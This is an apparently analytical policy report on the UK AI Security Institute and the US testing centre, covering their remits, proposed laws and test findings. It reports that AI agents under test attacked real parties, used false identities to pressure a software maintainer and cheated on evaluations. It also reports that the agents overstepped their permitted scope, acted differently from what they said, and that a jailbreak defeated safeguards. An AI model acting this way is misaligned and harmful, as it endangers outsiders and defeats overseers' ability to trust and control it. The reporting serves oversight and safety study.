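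Government testers such as the institute can also draw on national security information that AI companies lack, as CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* points out. For instance, a company may not know which details of a weapon are secret, and so may not recognise a dangerous answer from its model. The institute has close links with the people who do know. Adam Beaumont, its interim director until 2026, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency.

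The institute's connections to the prime minister's office may matter as much. Jade Leung was its chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser at the same time. A company that refused the testers access could expect the prime minister, whose government decides what AI law to propose, to hear about it. Because this pressure is informal, there is little direct evidence of how well it works. The improvement in access since 2024 is consistent with it, but equally consistent with Carpenter's account of agencies that won freedom through a reputation for competence.

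This kind of influence depends on the prime minister of the day. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the science ministry. The government divided the ministry's work among three departments, according to the UK government's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*. The institute moved to a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, according to the government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*. The same office houses an AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance, which directs the government's AI strategy and leads the adoption of AI across public services. This Taskforce is unrelated to the 2023 Taskforce. In September Leung became the institute's vice-chair and the new Taskforce's security adviser, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

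The move brought the testers closer to power and to the officials whose job is to spread AI. The government had separated testing from that job in 2023. Nobody has reported that the institute softened a finding to suit the Taskforce, and Leung's double role could just as easily help safety concerns get heard. But no law would protect the testers if their work conflicted with the effort to spread AI.

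Parliament has little control over the institute either, since the institute has no founding act that could require it to report to MPs. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Liam Byrne (2026) complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that a request for a meeting in July had gone unconfirmed for almost two months, and that the institute had then proposed a date when MPs were away. Byrne's committee needed the meeting for an inquiry into AI. One scheduling dispute is weak evidence of a wider problem, although the complaint did not concern a power the committee could enforce.

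### The law that ministers promised

The Labour government that took office in 2024 promised legislation in a ministerial commitment on the UK Parliament website, with binding requirements for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI systems" and a stronger role for the institute. According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, ministers also told MPs that they would soon consult on the law and would put the institute on a statutory footing to strengthen its "voluntary collaboration role". Such an act would have made the institute's mandate more stable but might not have made it any stronger.

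The government then became less definite. In July 2025, an MP asked whether the institute would get statutory powers. The minister Feryal Clark replied in *AI Security Institute* (2025) that expert regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. Under that approach, a health regulator can check how a hospital uses a diagnostic tool, but nobody is responsible for approving a general-purpose model before its release. In April 2026, Narayan gave much the same answer in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and described the institute's role as building evidence and suggesting mitigations.

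Events in the summer of 2026 increased the pressure for a law. In July, OpenAI disclosed that during a test its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents in the institute's own tests also took unauthorised actions online. In a letter on the UK Parliament's website, a parliamentary committee asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. In October, Narayan (2026) said in a speech at Imperial College London, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, "We will legislate wherever necessary."

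On the day of Narayan's speech, the government announced that it would explore using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect essential services from AI risks, including loss of control, and would look at how organisations could report near misses (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). Within days it took the first concrete step by tabling a new clause to the bill. Smith (2026) writes in a short commentary, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, that the clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. If this description is accurate, the UK, whose institute has no legal powers, could gain a strong one, but its limits would be vague, like the institute's remit. The power would belong to the government, which could have the institute's staff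 carry out the tests or give the work to somebody else.

*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported in October that ministers were struggling to agree how far a wider law should go and which risks it should address. There are also technical choices to make, such as whether a duty to test "a model" before release would cover the model alone or also the tools, passwords and internet access that let it act as an agent. eWeek's article raises this problem. The difference is large, since the July incidents involved agents that could reach real systems.

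The UK still had no legislative framework for frontier AI when the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November 2026. The committee called the institute's work "invaluable" but found ten gaps in the system around it. It put missing definitions of acceptable harm first and the lack of statutory access powers second. That order makes sense because a regulator that can demand a model still needs to know what result would be bad enough to act on. The other gaps included the lack of any power to halt a deployment and weak controls on companies' internal use of models before release.

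### Should access be compulsory?

The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group that studies data and AI, argued in a July 2026 report that companies should be required to give access to their models for testing. The report credited the AI Security Institute with world-class technical capacity, but found that the institute relied on companies' cooperation and had no connection to regulatory action, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). This left a gap between identifying risks and preventing them. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants a dedicated regulator that can compel access, set conditions for a model's release and intervene when someone identifies harm.

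A power to compel access would let the institute test models from developers that refuse to share them, as some reportedly did in 2024. For the three large companies that already share their models, a power to set conditions would make more difference, because the institute could act if a developer disregarded its findings.

One argument for keeping testing voluntary is speed. The institute was testing unreleased models within three months of its launch, while the law that ministers promised in 2024 had still not appeared more than two years later. Developers may also share more with a partner than with an inspector. In the Lords debate, the minister said that developers respected the institute, adding, "That is why it has early access". If the institute's findings could lead to a fine or a blocked release, company lawyers would have good reason to let testers see only what the law required.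 The work on internal monitors might be among the first to stop.

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends making the UK institute a technical body independent of ministers, but not a regulator. In 2026 the government instead moved it closer to the prime minister. According to CEPA's article, companies could face a confusing set of overlapping tests if every country developed its own standards.

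These arguments are reasonable against turning the institute into a regulator, but weaker against the Ada Lovelace Institute's proposal. A separate regulator could hold the powers and use them only when a company refused to cooperate, while the institute continued its joint research. The two bodies would not be fully separate, because the regulator would probably need the institute's experts to run its tests, and companies would know that.

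The voluntary record also comes only from companies that chose to take part, so it is weak evidence of how a reluctant one would behave. These companies may be cooperating partly because ministers have talked of replacing voluntary testing with a law, which gives them a reason to show that it works. They might cooperate less if that prospect disappeared. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, call the institute "highly effective" but consider its model of early access under threat because it depends on developers' goodwill.

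A British law would also have limits. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, and the Commons committee describes them as beyond the UK's jurisdictional reach. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a company could respond by not launching there. If a developer published its weights abroad, there would be no British launch to delay. A British regulator also could not have overruled the American order of June 2026. Compulsory access would work best with a company that wants British customers and has its own government's permission to share the model.

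## What the UK institute's model tests found and changed

The AI Security Institute's tests in 2026 gave the public early warning that AI models were getting much better at hacking. There is less evidence that the tests changed the models. In one documented case OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after the institute broke them, though the institute could not check the final version. Nobody has reported a developer postponing a release because of the institute's findings. The tests also went wrong once, in July 2026, when AI agents under test acted against real people and organisations.

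### Hacking tests

Most of the evaluations of named models that the AI Security Institute published in 2026 concerned hacking, according to the list in its *Updates on AISI's work*. Staff use two kinds of test. Narrow tasks each cover one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption, at four levels of difficulty. The hardest would normally need a specialist with ten or more years' experience. Cyber ranges are simulated networks where an agent has to plan and carry out a whole attack. One, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps spread over about 20 computers, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it.

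In spring 2026 the institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and then OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 passed an average of 71.4% of the expert-level tasks in a suite of 95 narrow tasks. Mythos Preview passed 68.6%, GPT-5.4 passed 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 48.6%. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, and GPT-5.5 was the second, succeeding in 2 of its 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no other model had completed either.

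The top two models' scores are too close to rank with confidence, but both models lead the other two by at least 16 percentage points. Two companies made the jump within weeks of each other, so the cause was probably general progress in AI rather than one company's special method.

These results don't show that either model could break into a well-defended company, because the ranges had no security staff responding to attacks, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. Failures are also hard to interpret, since an agent that stalls halfway may lack a hacking skill or may be unable to carry out a long plan. The institute also found that agents score higher when testers let them use more computing power, so a model that fails a test may succeed with more.

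Scores can also be too high because agents cheat. In July 2026 the institute reported cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. The reported rates are minimums because the automated monitor may have missed cases, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. When testers asked the models about the cheating afterwards, the models described it as wrong in fewer than half of the cases. Testers therefore have to check how an agent reached its answer before they can trust a success.

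The institute then built harder ranges with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency. The hardest so far is Zero Energy, a simulated corporate network with stronger security. Its designers did not plant a way in, so it is a better test of whether an agent can find unintended weaknesses. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models broke through in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra completed 11, because an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth.

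GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Thesis9 also points out that a set-up error gave the model a head start, no security team was responding, and testers had switched off its cyber safeguards. The result is still a large advance on April, when the best models were only just finishing a weakly defended network. But the result came late for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released on 3 September, having already classed its hacking ability as "Critical" in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The institute's December post gave the public independent support for a warning OpenAI had issued three months earlier.

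### How long defenders have to prepare

Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. While closed models, whose weights stay private, are ahead of open-weight ones, defenders have time to fix their systems before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put this lead at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

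Staff matched each open model with closed models that scored about the same and counted the months between their releases. They used 70 of the narrow tasks, with five attempts at each, and ran The Last Ones ten times per model. They tested two Chinese models:

| Open model | Narrow tasks | The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Level with Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier |
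| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Behind Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

The headline estimate of the lag fits GLM-5.2 well but understates how far behind DeepSeek V4-Pro was. DeepSeek V4-Pro could not match Sonnet 4.5 on one cyber range seven months after Sonnet 4.5 came out. Sonnet 4.5 was not among the best closed models at hacking when it was released, so DeepSeek V4-Pro was more than seven months behind the best closed models on that range. The institute treats its cyber range results as weaker evidence than its narrow task results because it has fewer ranges than tasks.

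A full-length range run with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost only about $1.19, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $85 for either Opus model. DeepSeek sometimes refused a task, but staff got past this by asking again.

The estimate might be slightly too long, because staff did not try hard to get the best out of the open models. It also compares them with closed models from before the April jump, so it cannot show how soon an open model will match Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, which is what defenders most need to know. A later joint assessment with the US centre found that another Chinese model, Kimi K3, also trailed the leading American models.

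### The July 2026 incident

In late July 2026, while comparing a new cyber range with an older one, the institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations, according to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*. Staff counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

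In the most serious run, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but it admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had stopped the agents.

The agents misbehaved in ten of 122 runs, or about 8%, but nine of those ten were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, so that model misbehaved in about a fifth of its runs. Even the higher figure is not a reliable rate, because some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, so their runs were not independent.

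Nobody had told the agents to attack outsiders, but institute staff had made it possible by giving them open internet access and switching off the developers' cyber filters to measure the most the models could do. OpenAI adds that the instructions named the networks agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not, but did not specify how they were allowed to use the internet. In some runs, a configuration error also led agents to conclude that no permitted solution existed. The institute had accepted the risk of open internet access with weaker models and, by its own account, did not reconsider quickly enough as the models improved.

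The institute had some warning. In April its staff had published an experiment in which an agent inside a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it, worked out the institute's name and inferred who one of its human operators was. The findings on cheating came out a week before the incident. Both showed agents doing things testers had not intended, though neither involved an attack on an outsider.

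General security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July, and staff ended every run within an hour of the alert. The behaviour had begun on 25 July, and the evaluation had no live monitoring.

Before going public on 4 August, the institute told GitHub, which hosts the software project, and worked with it to notify users and remove what the agents had left. Its disclosure named the models, described the institute's own mistakes and included a 35-page technical report. The disclosure reflected so badly on the institute that the incident seems unlikely to have been a stunt to show off developers' products. Some commentators had raised that possibility about this and similar incidents, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organisation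 disclosed similar behaviour on the same day, so the problem was not limited to the government tester.

The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and promised tighter control of internet access, live monitoring and better test design. By 1 October it had made these changes, with help from the NCSC, and could resume most evaluations, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The pause lasted about two months, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in the middle of it.

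The institute, Anthropic and METR, an independent evaluation group, have had access to the agents' transcripts. The institute and Anthropic shared their findings with each other before publishing separate analyses on 23 October, and METR was to carry out an outside review. The institute's analysis covers only why the model misbehaved, not the decisions that gave it the opportunity. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) is also about the model. METR could examine the institute's conduct more freely, but the institute invited METR and had to agree the scope of the review with it.

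### Which rules bind a government tester

The institute named only GitHub's terms of service as broken. These terms bind every user, and GitHub can enforce them by closing accounts. The institute also wrote its own sandboxing guidelines, which recommend fitting the isolation to the test, and it can change them.

The institute has no founding act, so no law specific to it sets safety standards for its tests, gives an inspector access to its systems or requires it to report an accident. General law still applies, including the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which makes unauthorised access to computers a crime. But the act's offences depend on what a person knew, intended or was reckless about, so it is poorly suited to an agent that picks its own targets without its operators knowing.

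In practice, the developers may have the most influence over how safely the institute works, because they can stop sharing their models. This gives the institute a strong reason to be careful with their secrets and reputations. Outsiders, such as the maintainer whom the agent targeted, have no similar leverage.

A more detailed mandate would have helped only if it had included the right details. A rule written in 2023 might well have allowed internet access, since the institute judged the risk acceptable for the models available at the time. A duty to have someone outside the testing team review such decisions as models improved would have been more useful. That duty could be combined with a broad remit, because it would limit how staff run their tests without restricting which dangers they look for.

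### Testing what models choose to do

Hacking scores show what a model can do when asked, while alignment tests check what it will do on its own when it has the chance to misbehave. The AI Security Institute had run alignment tests on several Claude models by November 2025, and described such tests as "still nascent" in *Investigating models for misalignment*. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes the methods its staff used to check whether models would sabotage AI safety research.

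The institute studied the July incident in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which investigated whether the model had attacked a real person because it mistook that person for part of the exercise. During long tasks, agents work from summaries of what they have done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the most serious action, added evidence that the target was a real outsider, and let Mythos 5 continue in a simulation.

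With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still continued it in 3 of 25 samples. Yet when they asked it directly, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person. Six of the seven models in this experiment showed the same mismatch between their answers and their actions. A tester who only interviewed these models would therefore have judged them too favorably.

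Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewards models too strongly for finishing tasks, but they lacked the information about developers' training to check. A legal power to demand training records might have helped, but clearer wording in the institute's remit would not have.

The researchers also built 100 simulated scenarios to see how common the behaviour was. Each gave a model a hacking challenge and a record of failed attempts. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The other six models did so in 8% or fewer, and two of them, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5, never did.

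Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5, but they may have behaved well because they recognised the test, not because they are safer. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer models did this much more often.

The institute had already tested GPT-6 Astra in similar simulations before the model's release. It published the results on 28 September in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AI Security Institute, 2026). Astra carried out a full attack in 29.2% of runs, according to *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did on a smaller set of tests. Astra often asked for permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as consent.

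After staff told Astra plainly that anything not listed was out of bounds, full attacks in the ten scenarios most likely to produce them fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. This supports the view that vague instructions contributed to the July incident, although they cannot explain all of it.

Astra may have attacked because it thought the whole situation was fictional, which casts serious doubt on its results. In 89% of runs in the 100-scenario test, it wrote that its tool results were fabricated. The institute had used a full simulation to keep the test safe, but this made the results harder to interpret. In July, however, Mythos 5 had also described its targets as simulated when they were real people. A model's suspicion that it is in a simulation is therefore a poor reason to ignore what it does there.

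OpenAI's own tests had the opposite result. Its system card describes Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Both sets of results could be right, since OpenAI's figure is probably a better guide to everyday coding and the institute's to how a model behaves when stuck on a hard problem with its filters off.

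The Astra test is good evidence that a broad remit can help. Within about five weeks of the incident, staff had tested an unreleased model for the same behaviour without new instructions from ministers. The test was covered by the founding paper's reference to losing control of AI systems. If the remit had covered only people who misuse AI, which is how ministers explained the word "security" in 2025, the test would have been hard to justify because its scenarios involve no criminal.

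### What developers did with the findings

A tester can find a flaw without publishing it, and publication does not show that the developer repaired anything. The public record for four releases in 2026 is uneven:

| Model | What the institute found | How it became public | Repair | Delay of release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | A general way around the cyber safeguards | The institute's evaluation | OpenAI updated the safeguards; the institute could not verify the result | None reported |
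| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Several vulnerabilities | Anthropic's system card, according to Transformer | Unclear | None reported |
| GPT-5.6 | Several vulnerabilities | OpenAI's system card, according to Transformer | Unclear | The US administration delayed it; no known link to the institute's findings |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unsanctioned attacks in simulations | The institute's post, 25 days after release | None reported | None reported |

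GPT-5.5 is the clearest case of a developer responding to the institute's findings. The institute's specialists found a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeated the safeguards on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied for the test. Digital Watch reports that OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking whether the final version worked. Nobody outside the company has shown that the fix succeeded. A right to retest the final version before release would have dealt with this.

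The institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-release tests, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who cite its parent department's annual report. That figure does not show how many of them developers fixed before release.

System cards could supply some of that information, since developers use them to report outside tests. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found and none from the US centre. Transformer argues from this that the British testers have been better at the work, and notes that they have almost six times the US centre's funding and more than three times its staff.

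The comparison is suggestive, but it can't show that the US centre found nothing, because companies write the cards and choose what to include. The centre may also have reported flaws privately or too late for publication. Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model only days before it went offline in June. A credit for finding a vulnerability also doesn't show that the company fixed it.

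The public could read about some of GPT-6 Astra's risk from the start. Gooding's article on the release, *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, reported that independent tests had found the model exceeding its permitted scope. OpenAI launched Astra with a new system that monitors for misaligned behaviour whenever the model uses tools. The institute's results would support this kind of protection, but OpenAI attributed it to its own experience using Astra internally. The institute's private feedback may also have contributed.

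The tests have had a more visible effect on people who defend computer systems. According to the AI Security Institute, the jump in hacking ability it measured in April prompted international warnings. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience after the Zero Energy results in December. Warning defenders comes closest to the institute's original mission of minimising surprise, and it requires no power over developers beyond access to their models.

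In October 2026 the AI Security Institute also began to set out technical practices that it wants developers to follow, partly because risks now appear while companies are still building a model. It wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements", but it hopes the practices will later inform formal standards.

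## The US centre: three names and a changing list of tasks

The American testing centre has had three names in about three years. Like the UK institute, it has no founding act and cannot compel developers to do anything. But its remit is now a short list of tasks, which makes the changes that came with each renaming fairly easy to see. The first renaming, in June 2025, came with a new list that dropped some of the centre's work and added more. The second, in autumn 2026, replaced "AI" with "SI", for "Super Intelligence", and barely changed the tasks.

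### A safety institute inside a standards agency

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe, secure and trustworthy development and use of AI, on 30 October 2023. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, which needs no vote in Congress and can be revoked by a later president. The order gave the Commerce Department new responsibilities for AI, and the department announced the US AI Safety Institute the same week to help carry them out. It placed the institute in NIST, which develops measurement methods and technical standards that companies mostly adopt by choice.

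*Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2023) said the institute would lead the government's work on AI safety and trust, especially by evaluating the most advanced models. It would also help develop standards for safety, security and testing, write standards for authenticating AI-generated content, give researchers places to test emerging risks, and work with similar institutes in allied countries. The announcement did not define "most advanced" or list the dangers to test for.

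A May 2024 strategy document gave the institute the mission of advancing the science, practice and adoption of AI safety. ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024) reports that this covered a range of risks, including those to national security, public safety and individual rights. Testing whether a chatbot could help someone make a nerve agent would have fitted this mission, and so would studying bias in loan-approval software. If the institute could not afford to do both, the mission gave its staff little help in choosing between them.

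The institute started work despite the loose wording. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, by the order's first anniversary it had staff, a consortium of about 280 outside members and agreements with leading AI companies, and had finished testing a new model before its release.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. He then issued his own order, reproduced in the Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, telling three of his advisers to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's. The AI Safety Institute was an obvious candidate for closure, since Commerce had created it to support responsibilities that came from the revoked order. But Congress has separately authorised NIST's work on AI standards, so NIST could keep a unit for that work without the order. The institute stayed in NIST, and its name did not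 change for more than four months.

The revocation shows that an institute can survive an unstable mandate. The president had withdrawn the main official reason for the institute's existence, and its staff carried on. But they had no legal protection, and the commerce secretary could give them a different job.

### June 2025: a new list of tasks

In late May 2025 the administration was planning to rename the institute the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). An early draft of the press release gave it largely the same responsibilities as before, including international work. A few days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a different name without the word "safety", the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

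Lutnick had described the centre's job in a way that still sounded like safety testing. At an awards ceremony on 27 May, he spoke of giving people somewhere to ask "Is this a safe model?" and added that "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

The table compares the centre's original remit, its June 2025 task list and its present list. The June 2025 list comes from Commerce's announcement, as reproduced by the non-profit SSTI, and the present list comes from NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

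| Subject | AI Safety Institute, 2023–24 | CAISI, June 2025 | CAISSI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main role | Lead the government's work on AI safety and trust | Act as industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research | Same |
| Risks to test | A spectrum, including national security, public safety and individual rights | Capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyber, biological and chemical ones | Same |
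| Standards | Safety, security, testing and the authentication of AI-generated content | Guidelines on security, and help for industry in developing voluntary standards | Same, but "NIST staff" replaces a named NIST laboratory |
| Foreign AI | Not mentioned | Compare American and adversary systems, follow the use of foreign ones, and look for backdoors and foreign influence | Same |
| Other federal agencies | General coordination | Develop tests and carry them out with defence, energy, homeland security, intelligence and White House science officials | Same |
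| Other countries | Align work with allied institutes | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, and secure US dominance of standards | Same |
| Outside researchers | Provide places to test risks | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Name for the technology | AI | AI | SI |

The 2025 list dropped individual rights, the authentication of AI-generated content, and public safety as a separate subject. It added foreign AI, which takes up most of two of the six tasks. The institute's founders had wanted it to align its work with allies' institutes, but CAISI was to resist foreign rules that the US government considered excessive.

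The new list was an improvement in one respect. A tester who joined in 2024 had to work out which of many risks mattered most, while one who joined in June 2025 could start with hacking, biology and chemical weapons. The list therefore reduced what Chun and Rainey call directive ambiguity, the leeway staff have in turning a mission into specific tests. But it did not rank the six tasks, so staff had no instruction on which to examine first if a new American model and a new Chinese model both needed examining in the same week.

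Accounts differed on how much the centre had changed. In the title of Lutnick's statement, the Commerce Department presented the reform as a transformation into something "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". MacKenzie, writing for an advocacy group in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name".

Both descriptions are partly true. Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer in 2026 that it was still testing frontier models and doing research, as it had since the Biden years. For the most dangerous capabilities, the new list mostly confirmed existing work. The change was much larger for anyone who had hoped the institute would study discrimination or help people recognise AI-generated images, because its remit no longer gave it a reason to do either.

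### Autumn 2026: "Super Intelligence"

The second renaming followed a general order on terminology, not one specifically about testing. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directs federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The White House reasoned that today's frontier systems far exceed what people imagined when they first used the older term. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

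The centre's task list changed in only two ways. "SI" replaced "AI" throughout, and two references to NIST's Information Technology Laboratory became references to "NIST staff". The second change lets the centre work on standards with a slightly wider range of colleagues. NIST may have made this change before the renaming, so it may be unrelated to the order.

The order also did not change which systems the centre could test. The law firm Wiley (2026) reports in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* that the order defines Super Intelligence as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence. That definition covers any machine-based system that pursues objectives set by people and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence a real or virtual environment, so it would include an email spam filter. Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence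 rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the technology industry, by contrast, usually uses "superintelligence" to mean an intellect that surpasses the best human minds in almost every field.

A reader who relies on the ordinary meaning could therefore badly misunderstand the centre's remit. "Commercial SI systems" covers the same products as before, but it might seem to refer to a handful of extraordinary models, or to none that exist yet. The old list did not define "AI" either, but that term had a settled meaning in federal law and was less likely to mislead.

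The definition may also change. The order told the president's science adviser to propose a legal definition of Super Intelligence within 60 days, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. That put the deadline at the end of November. If Congress adopted a narrow definition, limited to systems that outperform people in most fields, the centre's list might cover far fewer models even if the tasks on it stayed the same. A developer could then argue that its new model was outside the centre's remit because it was very good only at hacking.

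Congress may not adopt the term. Giella reports that Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said lawmakers would use "SI" only for frontier models that had reached that high standard or were close to it. California's governor has told the state's agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Wiley warns that federal terms could diverge from those in state laws, international standards and companies' compliance programmes. This would be a nuisance for a centre that helps to write standards, because companies might have to work out whether a federal guide to "SI" and an international standard on "AI" apply to the same product.

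NIST already uses both terms. By 30 September, the day after the order, it had changed the title of its main AI page to *Super intelligence*, but the page still listed the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name. The centre's page has the new name at the top and links further down to a "CAISI Assessment" of the Chinese model GLM-5.2.

The second renaming has so far not altered what the centre tests, though it seems to have created some editing work for staff and confused some readers. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on draft guidance about evaluating "SI-Driven Uplift". Testers had run uplift studies for years under the old terminology.

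### What the task list leaves open

The list is clearer than the mission it replaced, but several of its terms still have more than one reasonable meaning. For example, it is unclear whether the list covers the risk that people lose control of an AI system. The list does not mention this risk, although the UK institute's founding paper named it as a subject for early tests. But the three dangers on the list follow the words "such as", so staff can add others. After the summer of 2026, when models under test broke into real organisations' systems, staff could reasonably count loss of control among the risks to national security.

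Other parts of the list support a narrower reading. The centre is told to evaluate "capabilities", meaning what a model can do, but loss of control also depends on what a model tends to do without being asked. The only task that mentions "covert, malicious behavior" concerns adversaries' systems. A developer could argue that the drafters considered such behaviour and chose to leave out American models.

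The centre's staff appear to interpret their remit more broadly than that. Their research blog covers models that cheat during agent evaluations, and CAISSI has published practices for responding to incidents while companies train and evaluate models. Both subjects are close to loss of control, and the centre took them up without needing a new task. This is modest evidence that an open-ended list of tasks can help, although testers would need to detect cheating anyway to get reliable scores.

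"Demonstrable" is harder to interpret. It could mean that a risk has already caused harm, that a tester can show it in a laboratory, or only that specialists can describe a credible route from the model to the harm. The first meaning would defeat the purpose of testing before release. The second is more sensible but somewhat circular, because staff often run a test to find out whether a risk is demonstrable. If they suspect that a model can help a novice grow a virus, they would need an uplift study to show it, but a reluctant company could argue that the study is outside the centre's remit until the risk has been shown.

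The word does give staff a reason to decline speculative projects, which matters when a small team could spend years on dangers that nobody knows how to measure. Nobody has reported a developer using the word to refuse a test. Developers take part voluntarily, so they can refuse without giving a reason and have little need to dispute what the word means. The ambiguity would matter more if Congress gave the centre the power to compel testing and kept the same wording.

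The centre's responsibility for classified work is also uncertain. One of its listed tasks is to lead "unclassified" evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. But some of the most serious questions, such as whether a model's answer about a nuclear weapon is correct, may require classified information. Another task is to carry out evaluations with the Defense and Energy departments and the intelligence agencies, and this one is not limited to unclassified evaluations. The most likely reading is that the centre can take part in classified tests that another agency leads. The list does not assign the lead on classified tests to any agency, so a developer with a dangerous new model might not know whom to call, even though the centre is supposed to be its main contact.

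### Testing companies and promoting them

The most important problem with the list may be that its tasks conflict, which clearer wording would not fix. CAISI is supposed to find dangers in American companies' models. It is also supposed to be those companies' main contact in government, defend them against burdensome foreign regulation and help the United States dominate international standards.

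These tasks could easily conflict. Suppose CAISI finds that an American model helps novices with biological weapons, and a European government cites the finding to justify compulsory testing. The centre's own evidence would support a rule that its representatives might have to oppose. They could avoid opposing it by deciding that it was not "burdensome and unnecessary", but the list has no criteria for judging that. A junior tester could also guess that a finding about a Chinese model would be more welcome than a finding about an American one.

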